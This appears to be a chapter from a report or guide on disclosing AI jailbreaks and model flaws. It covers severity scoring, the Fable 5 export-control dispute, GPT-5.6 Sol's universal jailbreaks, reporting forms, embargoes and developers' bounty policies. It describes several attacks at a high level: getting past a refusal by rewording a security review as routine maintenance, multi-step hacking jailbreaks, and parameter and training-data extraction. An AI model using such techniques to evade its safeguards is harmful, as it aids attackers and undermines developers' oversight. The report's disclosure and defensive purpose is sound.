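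The number of companies a jailbreak affects matters more to governments than to a developer grading its own product. A jailbreak that works on five companies' models gets the same CJS score as an otherwise identical one that works on a single model. CNAS's axes also leave out the number of companies affected, but CNAS wants officials to test each reported jailbreak on models from across the industry.

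None of these scales accounts for where the model is deployed. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer-service chatbot with a model that can operate a company's infrastructure by itself, where the same jailbreak could do far more damage. CVSS has the same limitation. The newsletter cites research finding that choosing which software vulnerabilities to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. It also reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a method that accounts for whether attackers are exploiting a flaw. Even when a developer has graded a jailbreak technique, each company that builds on the model has to work out what a jailbreak could do in its own product.

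The CJS scale also covers only hacking, where a grader can often measure capability gain by giving the same task to another tool. For biological weapons, the grader has to rely on experts. Capability gain is a poor measure for a leaked home address, because the harm is to the person who lives there. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, including the manipulation of training data. Resilient Cyber's author would like the jailbreak scale to move to OWASP or a similar body, and discloses that he is a founding member of the OWASP project.

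### Developers as graders of their own models

He wants the move because a scale is less credible if the companies being graded own it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, make a similar complaint about individual grades. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to give a successful jailbreak a lower severity grade. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. In his experience, the companies listen but dispute severity and decide for themselves how soon to update their safeguards. He and Barton-Cooper also say that a finding that one company rates as most severe might barely interest another.

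Anthropic's rule that a grader may raise a provisional level but not lower it gives limited protection against a developer that wants a low grade. The developer can get one earlier, when scoring the axes, and a zero for capability gain ends the assessment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale but want equivalents for other catastrophic risks, and they want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count the case in published statistics. Such an appeal is a good remedy for a disputed zero, provided the expert can use the model and doesn't have to rely on the developer's description of the model's behavior.

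### Fable 5 from its release to the export-control order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to only a small number of Glasswing partners. Anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would in effect be using Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

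Before the release, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. According to CNAS, Anthropic also reported in the model's documentation that AISI had jailbroken single exchanges within hours and extended the method to long agentic tasks within days. Both reports can be true if AISI's jailbreak was deep but not universal.

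Researchers at Amazon then got past a safeguard in the public model. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report on their work and described it in a blog post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The researchers gave Fable 5 and other Claude models code containing vulnerabilities that were already public or that they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they reworded the request as routine maintenance. They then worked by hand to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

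The finding reached the government within days. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* cites reports that a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and worries about Chinese access to Mythos had alarmed the administration. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately.

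The parties disagree about what led to the order. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, that the government's letter did not specify the concern and that officials had given the company only "verbal evidence". It believed the order rested on a narrow jailbreak that had revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It said other public models could find these without any jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to withdraw models for such a reason, nearly all new releases would stop.

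CNAS gives an account less favourable to Anthropic. It says researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model, apparently obtaining information useful for cyberattacks. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. If so, Anthropic had a chance to avoid the order. In its statements, Anthropic doesn't mention being asked to do this or say when it first heard of the finding. CNAS does not explain how it knows.

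The administration said much less in public. CNAS quotes it as calling the source a "highly credible trusted partner", which reasonably describes Amazon, a partner in Glasswing. Officials never published an argument for the order, but one can make a serious argument from these facts. Only safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's hacking skills, and a trusted company reported getting past some of them. On the first day, nobody in government could be sure how much further the technique would go, and a later fix could not have undone any use a foreign intelligence service made of it in the meantime.

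This argument justifies a short precaution better than a long suspension, because officials could test how far the technique went. It also explains only part of the order, since an American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreigner. A ban on foreign nationals makes more sense as a response to worries about China than to the jailbreak.

### The evidence about the jailbreak

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with the government, Amazon and others. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all of which it considers less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had not mentioned Fable 5's exploit code in its statement of 12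 June, although people familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that such demonstrations were the main worry.

These tests are good evidence that the reported output gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence that the technique couldn't have produced anything worse, because the researchers used known and planted vulnerabilities, which may have been easy. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the capabilities unique to Mythos 5, but has not described any attempt to use it on harder problems. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself while the return of its product was at stake.

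Outside experts partly confirmed Anthropic's account. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Anthropic gave Moussouris the report and asked for her appraisal, though she told a reporter quoted by Willison (2026) that the company was not paying her. She concluded that the prompts supported defensive work and did not involve mass exploitation. Her reading is good evidence of what the report contained, but it can't rule out that officials had other information.

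According to Axios, the administration's response to one outside researcher whom Anthropic had brought in was to call the person a "radical Democrat". This does not address the technical argument.

Stamos also organised an open letter in which nearly 150 security leaders called on the administration to reverse its restrictions. He and others feared that companies would remove abilities that defenders rely on if the government restricted models for finding vulnerabilities. The signatures show that many security professionals shared this worry, but not how many of them had seen Amazon's report. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told CyberScoop that restricting exports of frontier models might sometimes be justified, but only through a transparent, risk-based process, which he called on Congress to create.

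The disputed jailbreak's CJS rating would depend mainly on capability gain. If Anthropic is right that other tools offered as much capability, the jailbreak rates CJS-0, however easily others could repeat it. A grader who found even a small capability gain would have to add the other scores. The technique worked on more than one vulnerability, so it would get some points for breadth. It relied on ordinary-looking requests, which might make it easy to discover, but the manual work involved would reduce its score for ease of weaponization.

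Anthropic also argued that the jailbreak had only reached its "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. This is convincing for the vulnerabilities, since Anthropic treats finding what other models can already find as low-risk. It is less convincing for the demonstration, because the list of safeguarded activities that Anthropic published with the draft scale classes exploit development as high-risk and says the classifiers are meant to block it. Anthropic can still say that this exploit was trivial, but that only bears on how much capability the jailbreak added and doesn't show that the safeguard worked.

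Anthropic has sometimes made severity part of the definition of a jailbreak. When another researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, a spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. On the CJS scale, a bypass that gives no such help is still a jailbreak, rated level 0. The CJS definition is better because people can agree that a safeguard failed even if they disagree about how much the failure matters.

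### The new classifier and the return of Fable 5

The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. By then the company had worked closely with the government to train a new classifier. If the classifier blocks a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases and that the rest may produce information too vague to help an attacker. Resilient Cyber reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) verified the figure. Anthropic claims only that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both the 99% figure and the account of CAISI's opinion therefore depend on Anthropic's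 own statements.

Even if the figure is accurate, it is less reassuring than it seems, because it covers only one technique and attackers can try repeatedly. If 1% of attempts get through and each attempt is independent, somebody who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The actual chance could be lower, since repeated attempts may fail for the same reason and Anthropic may notice the attacker and close the account.

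Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocks ordinary users' harmless requests more often during routine coding, but did not say how much more often. Moussouris had predicted in June that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. If the original jailbreak did not help attackers, the new classifier may have hindered defenders more than attackers.

### Stronger jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol

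On 26 June, the day CNAS published its essay, OpenAI gave a small group of government-vetted partners a preview of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from the security-research project disclose.io, reports that the White House cleared a wider release on 8 July. OpenAI released the model publicly the next day. It disclosed in the launch documentation that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks, often "within hours". Some kept working throughout long autonomous tasks in which the model looked for vulnerabilities and developed exploits.

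| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the jailbreak | Amazon researchers, in a public model | AISI, with privileged access before release |
| How widely it worked | Narrowly, according to Anthropic | Across hacking tasks, according to OpenAI |
| What it produced | Known or planted vulnerabilities and one demonstration exploit | Long autonomous work on vulnerabilities and exploits |
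| US government response | Barred foreign nationals for 18 days | Approved wider release |

The reported GPT-5.6 jailbreaks were broader and deeper than Amazon's. They may also have been harder for attackers to find, because AISI's testers are specialists with access that outsiders lack. The reports don't show how much the jailbreaks added to what attackers could already do, so nobody can calculate a CJS level from them. Still, on the public evidence, severity seems unlikely to explain why the government restricted Fable 5 and approved GPT-5.6 Sol.

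Timing is a possible explanation. OpenAI had limited its first release at the government's request and told officials who its early testers were, so officials were already involved when they decided on wider access. Fable 5 was already public when they heard about its jailbreak. OpenAI may also have repaired the jailbreaks before the launch, and it is unclear whether the White House knew of AISI's findings when it gave its approval. Warner had a less charitable explanation for the treatment of Fable 5, accusing the administration of being openly hostile to Anthropic. The public record doesn't show which of these mattered most.

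### Telling a government as well as the developer

A developer can fix a jailbreak, but it also grades the jailbreak's severity and has a reason to grade it low. A government agency can check that grade, test other companies' models and warn the people an attack might affect, which is a strong reason to tell an agency about a serious jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the confidentiality agreements that companies impose on testers to allow such reports.

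Governments can also respond in ways the finder never wanted. A developer that receives a report about a narrow jailbreak will probably adjust a classifier. In June the government used export controls, and hundreds of millions of people lost access to a model. It is not publicly known whether Amazon's researchers wanted this. Other researchers may now hesitate to report modest flaws to officials, and companies may become less willing to share their models with testers who might report them. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure over Fable 5 led Anthropic to open its unusually transparent programme for reporting hacking jailbreaks.

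Judging a flaw's severity depends heavily on who in government receives the report. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process in which they reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test them on other models, grade the severity and match the response to the grade, from a patch to complete withdrawal of the model. Under such a process, officials could have run Anthropic's comparison with weaker models before deciding what to do about Fable 5. A phone call between a chief executive and the White House is a poor substitute because neither side can repeat the experiment during the call.

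A researcher can't create that process but can avoid some of June's confusion. The developer and a technical agency should receive the same written report at the same time, so neither has to rely on the other's summary. The report should state which weaker models the researcher tried on the same tasks and whether they succeeded. If a model that anyone can use without a jailbreak does equally well, even on the hardest tasks the researcher can safely test, telling the developer is normally enough. The case for telling the agency is much stronger if the jailbreak produces something no other tool can, or if the developer dismisses the finding without testing it.

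A planned clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity may fill part of this gap. An executive order of 2 June gave the Treasury 30 days to set it up, and Axios expected it to handle reports of jailbreaks as well as other flaws. Anthropic has promised to take part and to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. *Policy Pulse* reported that the deadline had passed by early July. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, warned that month that the clearinghouse might end up collecting information and holding meetings, then stall when it had to make difficult decisions.

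## Reporting the flaw to every affected developer

A clearinghouse for flaws in AI models could pass one report to everybody who needs it. Until one exists, the researcher has to do that job, which takes seven steps:

1. Confirm the flaw and measure how often it appears.
2. Test whether it transfers to other models.
3. List everyone who could repair it or limit the damage.
4. Choose a channel for each of them.
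5. Send them all the same report on the same day.
6. Agree an embargo with a fixed end date.
7. Check that the repair works.

In an emergency, such as a chatbot showing customers one another's messages, the researcher should tell the company immediately and do the counting later.

### Confirming the flaw and finding out who shares it

A surprising answer may be specific to the researcher's account. Many chatbots remember earlier conversations, and somebody who has spent a week discussing fraud with one may get answers that nobody else would. The researcher should repeat the test in a new conversation with memory switched off, then ask a colleague to reproduce it from the written instructions alone, because if the colleague can't, the developer probably can't either.

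Researchers cannot fully confirm some flaws without taking something valuable. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues reported to OpenAI that they had found a way to extract part of a commercial model's parameters. They got OpenAI's approval before extracting them, checked the result with the company and then deleted the data. The approval removed much of the legal risk, and only OpenAI could compare the extracted numbers with the real ones. Another team could do the same if it had enough evidence from a smaller test to persuade the developer and the developer answered.

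Other companies' models may have the same flaw. Ruth Appel explains in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) that flaws often transfer between systems trained on similar data or built in similar ways. To test whether other models have the flaw, the researcher gives each model the same requests the same number of times. A researcher whose permission or safe harbour doesn't cover one of the models can still tell its developer about the flaw and leave the testing to them.

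A model unaffected by one attack may still be vulnerable to a variant of it. Carlini and colleagues therefore reported their attack to several services it did not affect, as well as to every service they knew to be vulnerable.

There are usually more parties to notify than affected models. Longpre and Appel include data providers, model developers, the hubs and hosting services that distribute models, app developers and government agencies. In the invented study of email assistants, the firm selling an assistant can make it get the user's approval before it sends anything, while the model's developer can train the model to resist hidden instructions. The researcher often won't know which products use a model, but can ask the developer, which knows its business customers, to warn them.

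### What a usable report holds

*In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, the 2025 proposal for outside testers, includes a standard report form. According to Longpre and Appel, a report on this form identifies the system, the time, the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates, and includes tags to help the developer set priorities. For flaws in a model's output, they also recommend reporting how often the bad output appears.

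In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a newer reporting system they designed after consulting 49 experts. Some of the experts wanted further details, such as how the reporter accessed the model and who else had already received the report. The table combines both sets of requirements in a report on an invented jailbreak.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System and version | Company A's chatbot, version of 4 May, standard mode, used through the website from Canada |
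| Time | 12 to 14 May, with the session identifiers |
| Observed and expected behaviour | The chatbot wrote a message impersonating a bank. It should have declined |
| Reproduction steps | Ten requests, 20 attempts at each, a new conversation every time. Exact prompts in an encrypted file |
| Policy violated | The ban on fraud in Company A's usage policy |
| Frequency | 3 harmful outputs in 200 trials |
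| Other systems | Company B's chatbot: none in 200 trials. Company C's: not tested |
| Who knows | Companies A, B and C, from today. Nothing is public, and we propose a 90-day embargo |

The version and access details matter because companies offer one model in many forms. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Claude, which has several versions and modes and is available through Anthropic's website, its programming interface and other firms' products. A safeguard in one of these may be missing from another. Session identifiers let the developer find the conversation in its logs. Developers and coordinators also want to know whether a flaw is already public, since that determines how fast they have to work. Only two of the 12 reporting forms that Longpre and colleagues examined include that question.

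A report seldom needs more than one harmful output, and the first message needs none. In that message, the researcher can name the type of flaw and ask for a secure way to send the rest of the report. Illegal images should never go into a report, for the legal reasons given earlier.

Longpre and colleagues print a sample report on the 2024 parameter extraction that shows how easily people fill in these fields wrongly. It lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, but according to the description, the complete extraction was from two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. It also lists the flaw as having already caused real-world harm, although the extraction was a research test. A developer sorting reports by these fields could send this one to the wrong team and treat it as more urgent than it was.

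### Three harmful outputs in 200 trials

Three harmful outputs in 200 trials is a rate of 1.5%. With so few cases the true rate could easily be different, so the report should also give a range. The formula in most introductory textbooks produces a 95% interval from −0.2% to 3.2%, and a negative rate is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this. If p is the observed rate, n the number of trials and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

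(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.015 and n = 200, this becomes (0.0246 ± 0.0194) / 1.0192, or about 0.5% to 4.3%. The developer should therefore plan for a rate between one harmful output in 200 attempts and one in 23.

Company B's chatbot produced no harmful output in 200 trials, and the same calculation gives it a range from zero to 1.9%. This overlaps with Company A's range, so the two chatbots could be equally vulnerable. A report that called Company B's model unaffected would go beyond the evidence.

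The formula assumes that the trials are independent and equally likely to produce a harmful output, which may not be true here. The 200 trials consist of ten requests with 20 attempts at each. If all three harmful outputs came from the same request, the rate for that request is 15%, with an interval from about 5% to 36%, and the other nine requests produced no harmful outputs in 180 trials. Company A would then look for a gap in how its safeguards treat one subject, which is much easier than repairing a weakness that appears everywhere. A report should therefore give the counts for each request as well as the total.

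AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, calls a report based on one or a few samples an "issue" and a report with data and a metric a "measurement". A screenshot would be an issue, and the invented report would be a measurement. A screenshot may still be enough if a single occurrence is serious, as when a chatbot reveals another customer's password.

### Twelve reporting systems and an attempt to connect them

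A finished report still needs somewhere to go. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents, run or proposed by developers, security agencies, public databases and others. They found five problems:

- Researchers can't find the channels. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had any, and fewer still knew of coordinators such as CERT/CC.
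- The scope is unclear, and each system classifies flaws differently. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme.
- The forms ask for different things. One of OpenAI's has seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, has 53.
- Reports stay where they arrive. Eight of the 12 systems have some process for coordinating with other organisations, but there is little evidence that developers tell competitors about flaws they may share.
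- Few forms explain what to do about material that is illegal even to possess.

These were prominent systems rather than a random sample, and the team looked at most of them in the summer of 2025. Anthropic has since opened its programme for finding jailbreaks, but a person who finds a flaw in four companies' models still has to learn four sets of rules.

FLARE-AI is an open-source website meant to connect the existing reporting systems, so that a researcher can write one report and send it to several of them. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site refers the reporter to the proper authorities and does not take the report. Otherwise it shows only the fields relevant to the case. Six are compulsory, and a thorough reporter can fill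 in up to 30. The site then produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and the reporter can download it without leaving a copy on the site.

The site then suggests recipients based on the systems named in the report. Longpre and colleagues describe a choice of dozens of developers, agencies and databases, but this was still mostly a plan when the site opened on 1 July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, called the site a demonstration that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. They appear not to have announced wider delivery since, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described the project as early-stage in August.

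For now, FLARE-AI is most useful for writing a report and finding out where to send it. The researcher should also send the report directly to each recipient, and count a recipient as informed only if it replies. It's worth checking the suggested list before submitting, because it can include public incident databases. Longpre and colleagues say that these databases should receive only public information, and a researcher reporting a jailbreak that hasn't been fixed has little reason to send them anything yet.

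Nobody has shown that FLARE-AI gets flaws repaired faster. Longpre and colleagues leave that to future research.

### CERT/CC as the coordinator

One of FLARE-AI's connections is to CERT/CC, which has coordinated software disclosures since the Morris worm. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how FLARE-AI passes the report to VINCE, CERT/CC's case system. Specialists at CERT/CC and the university's AI security response team review it and, if they think it warrants action, contact the affected developers, vendors and firms that build on their products. They can also give the flaw a CVE number, the standard identifier for a software vulnerability, and publish a note about it.

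A researcher can also report a flaw directly to CERT/CC through its *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, giving the product, its version, a technical description and the conditions an attacker would need. Reporters may use a pseudonym, and CERT/CC passes their contact details to vendors unless they ask it not to. According to CERT/CC's *Submitting a case*, the reporter first gets an email with a tracking number, which confirms only that the report arrived. The case stays pending while the coordinators decide whether to accept it.

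CERT/CC's form is for vulnerabilities, so it suits a prompt injection in a product better than a chatbot that insults people. According to CERT/CC, reporters who want the US cybersecurity agency CISA to act must use a separate platform, VINCE-NT, after 17 November 2026, but they can still reach CERT/CC through the older system. The federal clearinghouse that Anthropic promised to join is now called Gold Eagle. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes its work as coordinating repairs to software flaws that AI has discovered. A jailbreak is a flaw in the AI itself, so Gold Eagle may not handle it.

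British agencies have tried to adapt software disclosure to jailbreaks. In September 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI published *From bugs to bypasses*, a post by Kate S of the NCSC and Robert Kirk of AISI on how well vulnerability disclosure methods suit AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they thought that the new bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic could help reduce the risk. Professional Security reports that they suggested principles for bounty and disclosure programmes. They drew on the NCSC's disclosure toolkit and AISI's experience of judging a public red-teaming contest.

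The advice is mainly for companies setting up such programmes, but researchers can also cite it. If a developer replies that these are "content issues" and not vulnerabilities, the researcher can point out that two government bodies recommend a reporting process for jailbreaks.

### Agreeing an embargo and checking the repair

In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got ChatGPT to reproduce passages from its training data, including real people's contact details. They discovered the flaw on 11 July, reported it to OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, after a 90-day embargo. That period, which is common in software security, gave OpenAI time to respond without letting it postpone publication indefinitely.

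The 50 days before the report are harder to defend, at least by USENIX's current standard of prompt reporting. Confirming the flaw takes time, but a team can send a short warning first and the measurements later.

An embargo agreement needs a start date, an end date and a list of people either side may tell. It should also specify what happens if attackers start using the flaw or somebody else publishes it, since secrecy then mainly keeps defenders uninformed. A researcher can reasonably agree to a developer's request for more time if the developer explains what work remains and when it will finish, but "we are still looking into it" is not enough. Embargoes on prompt injection have to end on a set date rather than with a patch, because a complete patch may never come.

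To check a repair, the researcher needs the developer's permission to repeat the attack, preferably in writing, or an automatic ban may end the test. Even if the repeated attack produces no harmful output, the repair may not have worked. Suppose Company A changes its safeguards and the team repeats its 200 trials and gets no harmful output. If the true rate had been 1.5% and the repair had done nothing, this result would still have a 5% chance of occurring. If the true rate had been 0.5%, the low end of the interval, the chance would be 37%. Ruling out a rate of 0.5% with 95% confidence takes about 600 trials with no harmful output. The developer should run most of them, since it can do so without sending any harmful output to an outsider.

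A check of the developer's fix should include reworded versions of the attack, every product named in the report, and some harmless requests to see whether the new safeguard blocks them. Researchers who extracted training data from a model in 2023 distinguished between patching an exploit and fixing the vulnerability behind it. A company can block one prompt while the model still has other people's data in its parameters. A researcher who has confirmed only that one prompt no longer works should report only that.

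### When nobody replies

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI. He wrote to the address that the company's bounty programme gave for model problems and attached screenshots of several answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He and Gleave say he received only an automated response.

They suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some silences, because a written record of a risk could later help someone prove that a company had been negligent. They also allow for disorganisation or too few staff, and from outside these look the same. A researcher doesn't need to know the reason to take the next step:

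1. After three working days, send a short message through a second official channel, such as the security form. It should name the type of flaw, leave out the method and ask for a person to talk to.
2. After a week, approach the company's safety staff through a colleague or an organisation that already tests its models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have found such personal contacts necessary, though most researchers don't have them.
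3. After two weeks, take the case to CERT/CC or another coordinator.
4. When the embargo proposed in the first message ends, announce that the company has not answered. The announcement can describe the kind of flaw without revealing the method.

This timetable is too slow for a jailbreak that may help somebody build a chemical weapon. In that case the researcher should write to both the company and a government institute on the first day. Institutes have more influence with some companies than with others. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and fix vulnerabilities, so they have contacts there. A researcher can't assume that the institutes have equally good contacts at every developer.

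The last step is worth little if the researcher skips the earlier ones. Shayne Longpre told Stanford HAI that people either email flaws to developers and never hear back, or publicise them on social media to shame the company. Neither ensures that the flaw gets fixed. A public complaint is more persuasive when the researcher can show three dated messages and a case number.

### When the developer disputes the finding

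A developer who says that a flaw doesn't exist may have tested for it too few times. If the flaw produces harmful output in 1.5% of attempts, somebody who makes 20 attempts has a 74% chance of seeing none. It takes about 200 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful output. So the researcher should begin by asking how many attempts the developer made, on which version and with what settings. A joint session, in which both sides watch the same test, often settles the dispute faster than more emails.

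If both sides see the same output but the developer doesn't consider it a flaw, more trials won't help. The researcher should point to the rule that the output violates and ask for the developer's reasons in writing. Disagreements about severity should go to an independent expert, if the developer will accept one. Longpre and colleagues describe a small precedent at the 2024 DEF CON hacking conference, where participants in a red-teaming event submitted reports with statistical evidence and an independent panel mediated disputes over them. The organisers had told participants in advance what the model was for, which gave the panel a standard to judge against.

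Few researchers who report flaws have access to such a panel. If the developer refuses any outside opinion, they can take the reports and the refusal to a coordinator, and then to a government agency if the danger justifies it. Any later publication should include the developer's objection, since the researcher might be wrong, and state how many times each side tried to resolve the dispute, so that readers can judge it better.

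### When rivals share the flaw

Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and advised the FLARE-AI team, told Carnegie Mellon University that a person who spots a problem in one system usually isn't checking every other vendor for the same weakness. The first developer to hear of it could warn the others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has arranged for members to share such information, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the arrangement. Until it does, researchers have no good reason to rely on it.

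The researcher should write to each company separately on the same day and tell each that the others have the report. The researcher should do this before signing any confidentiality terms, because an agreement with the first company may forbid telling the second. The companies also need to keep the flaw confidential until the same date, because if one repairs and announces it earlier, attackers will know what to try on the rest.

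If the companies can't agree on a disclosure date, the reporter can turn to CERT/CC, which puts several vendors into one shared case so that they all see the same information and the coordinator doesn't have to relay messages between them. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* similarly aims for the agency, the vendors and the reporter to disclose simultaneously. Competitors may dislike learning of each other's weaknesses, but every alternative leaves some company's customers waiting for a fix.

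One slow company shouldn't be able to delay disclosure indefinitely. After one justified extension, the coordinator or researcher should warn the company of the final date and keep to it. Before then, a government agency can press the company to act. If the company still has no fix by then, its users at least need to know which feature to avoid.

### When nobody can recall the model

The developer of an open-weight model can't repair existing copies, but it is still the first to tell because it can correct the next version and may know who uses the current one. The researcher can write to the hosting services next, on the same day. A company that runs the model for customers can add a classifier in front of it, and a hub that offers the model for download can put a warning on its page or replace the file with a safer version. Firms with products built on the model can restrict what those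 products do.

Many people will have retrained the model and published the result under a new name. Longpre and colleagues leave the handling of flaws that spread this way to later work on FLARE-AI. No reporter could track down every copy alone, but a hub can help by searching for models whose pages name the original. If dozens of firms are affected, it makes sense to bring in CERT/CC early and let it contact them.

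An embargo is still useful here because hosting services and product makers need a few weeks to protect their users. But not every copy will be repaired by the time it expires, so anyone running an old copy on their own machine will be as exposed as before, as will anyone they might harm with it. If the flaw could help somebody kill people, the researcher should tell a government institute at the same time as the developer. Finally, the researcher should publish a warning that identifies the affected versions and the available precautions but omits the prompts.

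Some reports about open-weight models aren't worth sending. Developers already know that anyone with the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing, and they can't do anything with another demonstration. A report is useful if it describes a risk that a host or product maker can still reduce, such as a hidden instruction that makes the model leak its users' files.

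## What developers accept, pay for and keep confidential

Even a clear report may have no effect if the company has no channel for receiving it or has already ruled jailbreaks out of scope. To find out how common these obstacles are, Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They took the companies from product lists by the market-research firm Gartner and looked for each company's policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines.

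Researchers found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the 264 companies (36%), not even an email address. About 40% run a bug bounty, and 16% accept reports without paying for them. The other 21 companies give little more than a contact address. Only 48 companies (18%) mention AI flaws in their policies, and the figures on what companies accept come from those 48.

| Type of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope | Share in scope |
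|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (confident false answers) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The 27% for jailbreaks therefore means three of the 11 policies that mention them, or about 1% of all 264 companies. If one of the other eight changed, the rate would rise to 36%. Piao and colleagues in places give 42% for harmful output and 17% for hallucination, but their counts work out at 45% and 14%.

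A company can accept a flaw that its policy never mentions. The policy for Cursor, a coding tool, does not mention AI, but its maker has fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. The study's coverage also ends in August 2025, before Anthropic opened its programme for hacking jailbreaks.

Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 companies).** These state how they treat AI flaws. Nine encourage reports and explain their rules, 29 merely add AI products or attacks to an existing list, and eight, including OpenAI, send AI problems to a separate channel that pays nothing.
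- **Silent (115).** These accept reports but don't mention AI. For 49 of them, the bounty platform's form offers AI categories anyway, so a researcher can submit a jailbreak without knowing whether it counts.
- **Restrictive (103).** These refuse AI reports or have no channel.

The last label is misleading, because only seven of the 103 refuse AI reports. The other 96 have no channel for flaws of any kind. Google and Anthropic are among the nine "proactive" companies, which encourage reports, but Google rejects jailbreaks and Anthropic's public bug bounty excludes them.

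### The case for leaving jailbreaks out

Bug bounties pay for defects that engineers can reproduce and remove, but engineers often can do neither with jailbreaks. Among the companies that explained why they exclude some AI flaws, eight wanted a demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said the results were hard to reproduce. Google told researchers that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google also says that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

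This argument is serious because a company that paid for every working prompt could end up buying many versions of the same weakness, and the people best able to reduce that weakness would spend their time reading submissions. Piao and colleagues add that nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the spelling in an abusive letter.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that the work need not take long, since some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 within weeks of Amazon's report, which gives this some support, although the classifier targeted one technique and also blocked a larger number of harmless requests. Even if defenders can block a class of jailbreaks quickly, Google could still be right that the underlying problem will take years to fix.

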